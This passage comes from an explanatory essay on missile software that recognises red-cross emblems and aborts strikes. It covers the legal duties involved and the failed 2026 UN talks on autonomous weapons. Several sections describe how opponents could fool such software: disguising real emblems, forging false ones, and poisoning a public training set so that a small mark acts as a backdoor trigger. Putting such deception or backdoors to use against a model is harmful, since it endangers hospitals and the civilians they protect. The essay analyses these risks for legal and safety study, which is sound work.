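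The table also overstates the software's benefit, because it counts only marked hospitals. Careless planning also endangers homes, schools and unmarked clinics, which the software does not protect. Suppose that without the software commanders would mistakenly strike 100 protected places, 10 of them marked hospitals, and that the software saves eight of the ten. The total falls to 92. If less careful checking then raises mistakes of every kind by 8.7 per cent, the total returns to 100. Marked hospitals are still safer than before, but other civilians are in more danger.

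Scholz and Galliott's design would log for later review the decision about which protected objects are expected. If the log also recorded every abort, it would show who had ordered a strike on a hospital. Each abort would also waste a missile, so commanders might check more carefully than before. If mistaken orders fell from ten to eight and the software cancelled half of them, four hospitals would be hit instead of five. Nobody has measured whether commanders would become more or less careful when a weapon can abort a strike. The Australian Army's experiment with cadets tested only whether people follow labels on a screen.

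### False emblems and loss of trust

A false emblem that works protects a military target for the cost of some paint. Scholz and Galliott address this with their rule that weapons ignore expected emblems, so a false cross on a depot would stop only one strike, or a few, until planners had checked it. A truck or rocket launcher may have time to drive away before then.

The reply also creates a risk that planners who have found many false emblems will start to treat real ones as tricks. They would then enter a real hospital's emblem as an expected fake, and the weapon would ignore it.

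False emblems could also lead an army to stop using the software. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of 1,000 planned strikes, the abort function correctly cancels eight on hospitals and wrongly cancels 50 on lawful targets that opponents have marked with convincing false emblems. Commanders would see 58 aborts, 86 per cent of them unjustified, and many would conclude that the software was faulty.

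Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, lists making an opponent lose faith in its AI among the reasons an army might use countermeasures against it. The attacker doesn't have to control which errors occur, because errors of any kind may lead the opponent to shut the system down. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a shorter article by Kwik for the Lieber Institute, gives a fictional example. An army's automatic sentry guns shoot villagers carrying toy turtles, because the enemy has printed the toys with a pattern that the guns' software misidentifies as a rifle. The army then withdraws the guns.

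In that story, switching off the system makes the villagers safer, because the guns endangered them. Switching off an abort function has the opposite effect, because the army keeps the missile and loses only the software that might have spared a hospital. An army could also disable the emblem check in a target-selecting weapon and leave the rest running, which would be even worse.

Scholz and Galliott expect open code to put moral pressure on arms companies that ignore it, and they suggest a recommended standard for recognising protected objects. A standard could require manufacturers to fit the software, but it would be much harder to ensure that a commander left it on during a war if 50 of its last 58 aborts had been false alarms.

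### One detection or several

How often an attack succeeds depends on how many detections the software needs before it cancels a strike. Suppose that it examines ten frames and aborts if it finds an emblem in any one of them, and that a disguise hides the emblem in 72.5 per cent of frames, as a poster hid a stop sign outdoors in 2018. If the frames were independent, the chance of detecting the emblem at least once would be

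1 − 0.725¹⁰ = 0.96, or 96 per cent

A disguise that works in almost three quarters of frames would therefore fail on nearly every approach. But the same rule helps forgers. A false emblem that fools the software in only 5 per cent of frames would cause an abort with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40 per cent

Developers can require more detections. The table shows what happens under the same assumptions.

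| Frames with a detection needed to abort | Disguised real emblem recognised | False emblem accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 96% | 40% |
| 2 of 10 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% | 1% |

Requiring three detections almost stops this forger but leaves nearly half of the disguised hospitals unprotected. Choosing how many detections to require is a moral decision because it determines how many lawful attacks an army will give up to spare a hospital.

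Errors tend to repeat across real frames, because whatever causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. The paint, the light and the viewing angle barely change, and a detector normally produces the same output for the same image. A camera running at 30 frames a second records ten frames in a third of a second. A missile flying at 250 metres a second moves about eight metres from one frame to the next, which makes an emblem 500 metres away look less than 2 per cent larger.

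In the extreme case, where all ten frames give the same result, the software recognises the disguised emblem on 27.5 per cent of approaches and accepts the false one on 5 per cent. If the frames were independent, the figures would be 96 and 40 per cent. If they behave like two independent groups of five, the figures are 47 and 10 per cent.

Assuming independence can also make an attack look weaker than it is. A false cross might work only at one range, which accounts for 5 per cent of the frames in a long approach, yet make every missile that passed through that range abort. A disguised emblem might become visible on every approach, but only in the last quarter, when the missile can no longer turn away. An average over frames does not show these patterns, so the figures of 96 and 40 per cent illustrate the rule but do not predict how a weapon would perform.

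### What the law requires of the attacking side

The Geneva Conventions protect a hospital with or without an emblem, so its legal status does not change if an enemy paints over the cross or software fails to detect it. If the attackers know from another source that the building is a hospital, the software's failure to raise an alert does not permit them to strike.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances. An abort function could help attackers meet the duty to cancel, because it may detect an emblem after launch.

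Software that recognises the red cross cannot replace the other duties. The ICRC concludes that neither technical features such as self-deactivation nor instructions issued before the attack are enough by themselves to satisfy the duty to take precautions. Its paper discusses autonomous weapons, but the reasoning also applies to a missile with an abort function. A commander who skipped a feasible check because the missile could recognise red crosses would be breaking the law, even if the missile then aborted. Relying on the software in this way could cancel its benefit. The law forbids it, but commanders may not obey the law.

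The ICRC adds that the duty to take precautions may sometimes oblige an army to choose an autonomous weapon that a person can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can stop. By the same logic, an army with two otherwise equal missiles might have to use the one with an abort function, depending on how well that function worked against the opponent.

The law also affects how sensitive the software should be. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a building normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. A detector does not report a cross that scores just below its threshold, so no one learns of the doubt. The presumption is a reason to set a low threshold and to accept a detected cross after only a few frames. But no fixed setting can determine whether a target is lawful, because, as the ICRC stresses, that takes human judgement about the particular case.

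Users also have to understand how a weapon might fail under attack. The ICRC lists adversarial attacks and spoofing among the things that the user of an autonomous weapon must take into account. It compares this with precision-guided bombs, where a commander has to know whether the bomb steers by GPS or by laser to judge how a GPS spoofer or a smoke screen would affect it. Using a weapon without being able to anticipate its effects is close to what the ICRC calls "blind firing". An army that relied on emblem recognition without testing it against deliberate deception would struggle to meet this standard.

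Recognising surrender raises a further problem, because software could detect a sign correctly and still misinterpret it. Scholz and Galliott want their software to respond to basic signs of surrender, but no single sign has an agreed meaning. According to the ICRC, states such as Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

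### Whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine

Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, and separately forbids improper use of the red cross and red crescent. Additional Protocol III of 2005 extends the rules on misuse to the red crystal. Scholz and Galliott call a false cross on a military object perfidy. However, a false cross that only keeps missiles away from a depot does not itself kill, injure or capture anyone, although painting it would still be misuse of the emblem. Kwik uses the term "simple perfidy" for such deceptions, which the deceiver does not follow with an attack.

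A pattern that only software misidentifies as a red cross is harder to classify. Perfidy involves inviting an adversary's trust, and Kwik asks who the adversary is when the deceived party is an algorithm. One view is that the software extends its user's will, so the user has been deceived. Kwik prefers the view that the rule protects people's trust, and that a machine can't be deceived because it only executes its programming. The case for perfidy is stronger if a person cancels the strike after seeing a false alert.

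On Kwik's preferred view, the same pattern could have a different legal status depending on the product it fools. If it fools Athena AI, which only alerts an operator, a human being is deceived too, whereas an abort function would cancel the strike without anyone being deceived. The invisible cross that Scholz and Galliott feared might therefore escape the rule against perfidy that they rely on to deter forgers. It is also unsettled whether such a cross would count as misuse of the emblem, since nobody looking at it would see an emblem.

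Proving intent would be difficult too. The Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical case in which soldiers' sunglasses cause an enemy tank to classify them as ICRC staff. The army that issued the sunglasses can observe that the tank doesn't fire, but not which label its software gave the soldiers. It may honestly believe that the sunglasses work like camouflage, which is lawful. If a pattern was computed to produce the label "red cross", the computer files would show that intent, provided investigators could obtain them.

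Kwik also considers making software falsely detect dozens of civilians on a roof, so that it cancels the strike as disproportionate. Kwik is inclined not to call this human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but accepts that others could argue the opposite. The trick would work against a system that weighs civilian harm, like Arkin's ethical governor, but not against an abort function, which does not weigh it.

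### When a countermeasure counts as an attack

If someone tampers with a hospital's emblem and a weapon hits the hospital as a result, each side may deny that it was the attacker. This matters because the strictest duties to protect civilians, including proportionality, fall on whoever carries out an attack. The defending side must still take constant care to spare civilians, but its duties are much less demanding.

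The Kwik article treats countermeasures as generally lawful ruses. They become attacks when the person behind them intends them to cause death, injury or damage, or can foresee that they will, even though another side's weapon fires.

Under this approach, someone who disguised an ambulance's red cross so that a target-selecting drone would strike it would be attacking the ambulance, and possibly committing a war crime. The Asser Institute (2024), where Kwik works, gives the related example of making software classify a hospital as a target. The case is less clear when the weapon uses recognition only to abort a strike that another person has already ordered, because whoever disguises the cross removes the last safeguard but does not aim the missile. Kwik's emphasis on intention suggests that they would still be an attacker if they knew the missile was coming and wanted it to hit the hospital.

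Putting a false emblem on a depot usually would not count as an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Kwik notes that some lawyers might disagree if the emblem seriously damaged the other side's operations. The answer also changes if the cancelled weapon foreseeably comes down on something else, as in Kwik's example of a roof pattern that makes a drone crash into a block of flats. A missile that aborts close to its target still comes down, so anyone who puts a false cross at the edge of a village might have to consider where it would land.

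Lawyers disagree about whether people are responsible for harm they foresee but don't want. Under the Oslo Manual of 2020, an expert restatement of the law of armed conflict, people are responsible for an enemy weapon's strikes if they direct it at targets they choose or intend it to strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will strike indiscriminately, the weapon's user keeps the duties of an attacker. Kwik would transfer those duties to the person who interferes with the weapon in this case too, because even a careful user often can't detect an adversarial pattern before it takes effect. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, argues that a "parry", which deflects violence without choosing where it goes, does not make someone the attacker.

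The dispute has practical consequences because electronic warfare is already making missiles miss their targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*.

An opponent could slip altered pictures into the public collection of red-cross images that Scholz and Galliott propose, so that software trained on it ignored any cross with a small mark beside it. This is a backdoor, a hidden fault that takes effect only when the attacker displays a trigger, in this case the mark. Kwik considers backdoors the countermeasures most likely to count as attacks, because the attacker controls when and how the error occurs. Tampering that made the software less accurate months later would be less likely to qualify, because the attacker could not foresee any particular harm.

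Kwik says that the side that fired the weapon still has to keep checking whether its systems are reliable, but that it is responsible only for countermeasures it could foresee and identify. After more than a decade of published experiments, an army could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen attempts to fool its image recognition, though it might plausibly say that it could not have identified a particular pattern. It would also hold most of the evidence, since usually only the weapon's owner can examine the software afterwards. Kwik belongs to a group of lawyers drafting a manual on AI in warfare, which is due to run from 2025 to 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*.

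### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Scholz and Galliott accept that adding an abort function to an existing missile would require such a review, because it changes how the missile works. They note that reviews have traditionally examined a weapon's technical performance and left decisions to people, so reviewers would need new methods to assess software that makes decisions itself.

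In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) examines who must review AI weapons, when, and by what standards. Buchan also asks whether the duty to review has become customary law, which would bind states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, such as the United States.

The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including changes caused by machine learning. Developers would have to retrain emblem-recognition software whenever opponents found a new disguise. If every new version needed a review, opponents could change disguises faster than lawyers could approve the retrained software. If minor updates needed no review, an army might be using software that nobody had reviewed in its current form.

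A reviewer would also have to decide what evidence of reliability to accept. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single reliability score, because performance depends on the task, the surroundings and the user. A rifle that works in a laboratory may jam in a desert, though a trained marine will keep it firing longer than a beginner. The article uses this argument to reject blanket claims that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to be lawful. The argument applies equally to a manufacturer's claim that its software recognises 99 per cent of emblems.

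The comparison with a rifle is incomplete because sand affects a rifle by chance, whereas an opponent can search for the conditions in which software fails and then create them. A review that covered only weather, distance and ordinary damage to emblems would miss the cases where the failure rate is highest.

### People and software as each other's safeguard

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) argues from adversarial examples that people should stay in control of autonomous weapons. Slight changes to a picture of a school bus have led a network to classify it as an ostrich, a mistake no human operator would make. A person who takes a real part in the decision can therefore act as a fail-safe. Even if autonomous weapons one day make fewer errors than soldiers on average, they could still make rare and disastrous ones that a person would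 have prevented.

This is a strong argument about target-selecting weapons, where a software mistake can start an attack. In an abort function, the software instead acts as a fail-safe against a person's mistake. People and networks tend to fail in different ways, so each could catch some of the other's errors, but only if the person keeps checking as if the software were not there.

Amoroso and colleagues also show that human supervision can fail if the software gives misleading information. In one experiment they describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The network still recognised the truck, but the module meant to explain its answer pointed only to the clouds in the background. An operator who relied on such explanations to decide whether an alert was genuine might dismiss a correct one. Software that only advises raises the same concern, since an attacker can feed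 it false information too.

They overstate the threat when they write that people are now systematically carrying out adversarial attacks on systems in the real world. Their example is an experiment in which scientists projected light on a stop sign. Their conclusion does not depend on this claim. They favour a precautionary approach that demands a high degree of human control because nobody knows how many weaknesses remain to be found.

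To make that control verifiable, they support a "glass box" proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. Weapons would automatically record how operators took part in each attack, and states would hand the records to a treaty body if it had good reason to suspect a violation. Scholz and Galliott propose a similar log but do not say that anyone outside the army should see it.

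### The limits the ICRC wants

In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC asks states for a treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is any weapon whose effects its user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which the ICRC says is likely to include many that use machine learning. The other is any weapon designed or used to target people directly. Amoroso and colleagues had already pointed out that a system may be predictable until someone attacks it, which is a difficulty for a ban based on predictability.

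The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants limits on how long they operate, how large an area they cover and how many strikes they make. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off, as far as feasible.

If armies kept to these limits, a target-selecting weapon would rarely come near a hospital, and emblem recognition would be a last resort instead of the main protection. A disguised red cross would then endanger far fewer people. The limits would not affect an abort function on a missile aimed by a person.

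### The UN talks of November 2026

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC repeated their call for binding rules. According to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, they said that the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva that November, offered "the clearest path available". States have discussed autonomous weapons under this convention for more than ten years. The ICRC considered a draft by a group of government experts already sufficient as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

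The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Decisions under the Convention need consensus among its 128 member states, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) adds that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report.

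The states instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Stop Killer Robots' headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting one or open to negotiating one.

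Existing law will govern weapons that select their own targets for at least the next two years. The talks were not about abort functions, because a person selects the target in weapons that have them. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would not require armies to install abort functions or forbid opponents from fooling them, so the international protection against countermeasures that Scholz and Galliott hoped for would need a separate agreement.
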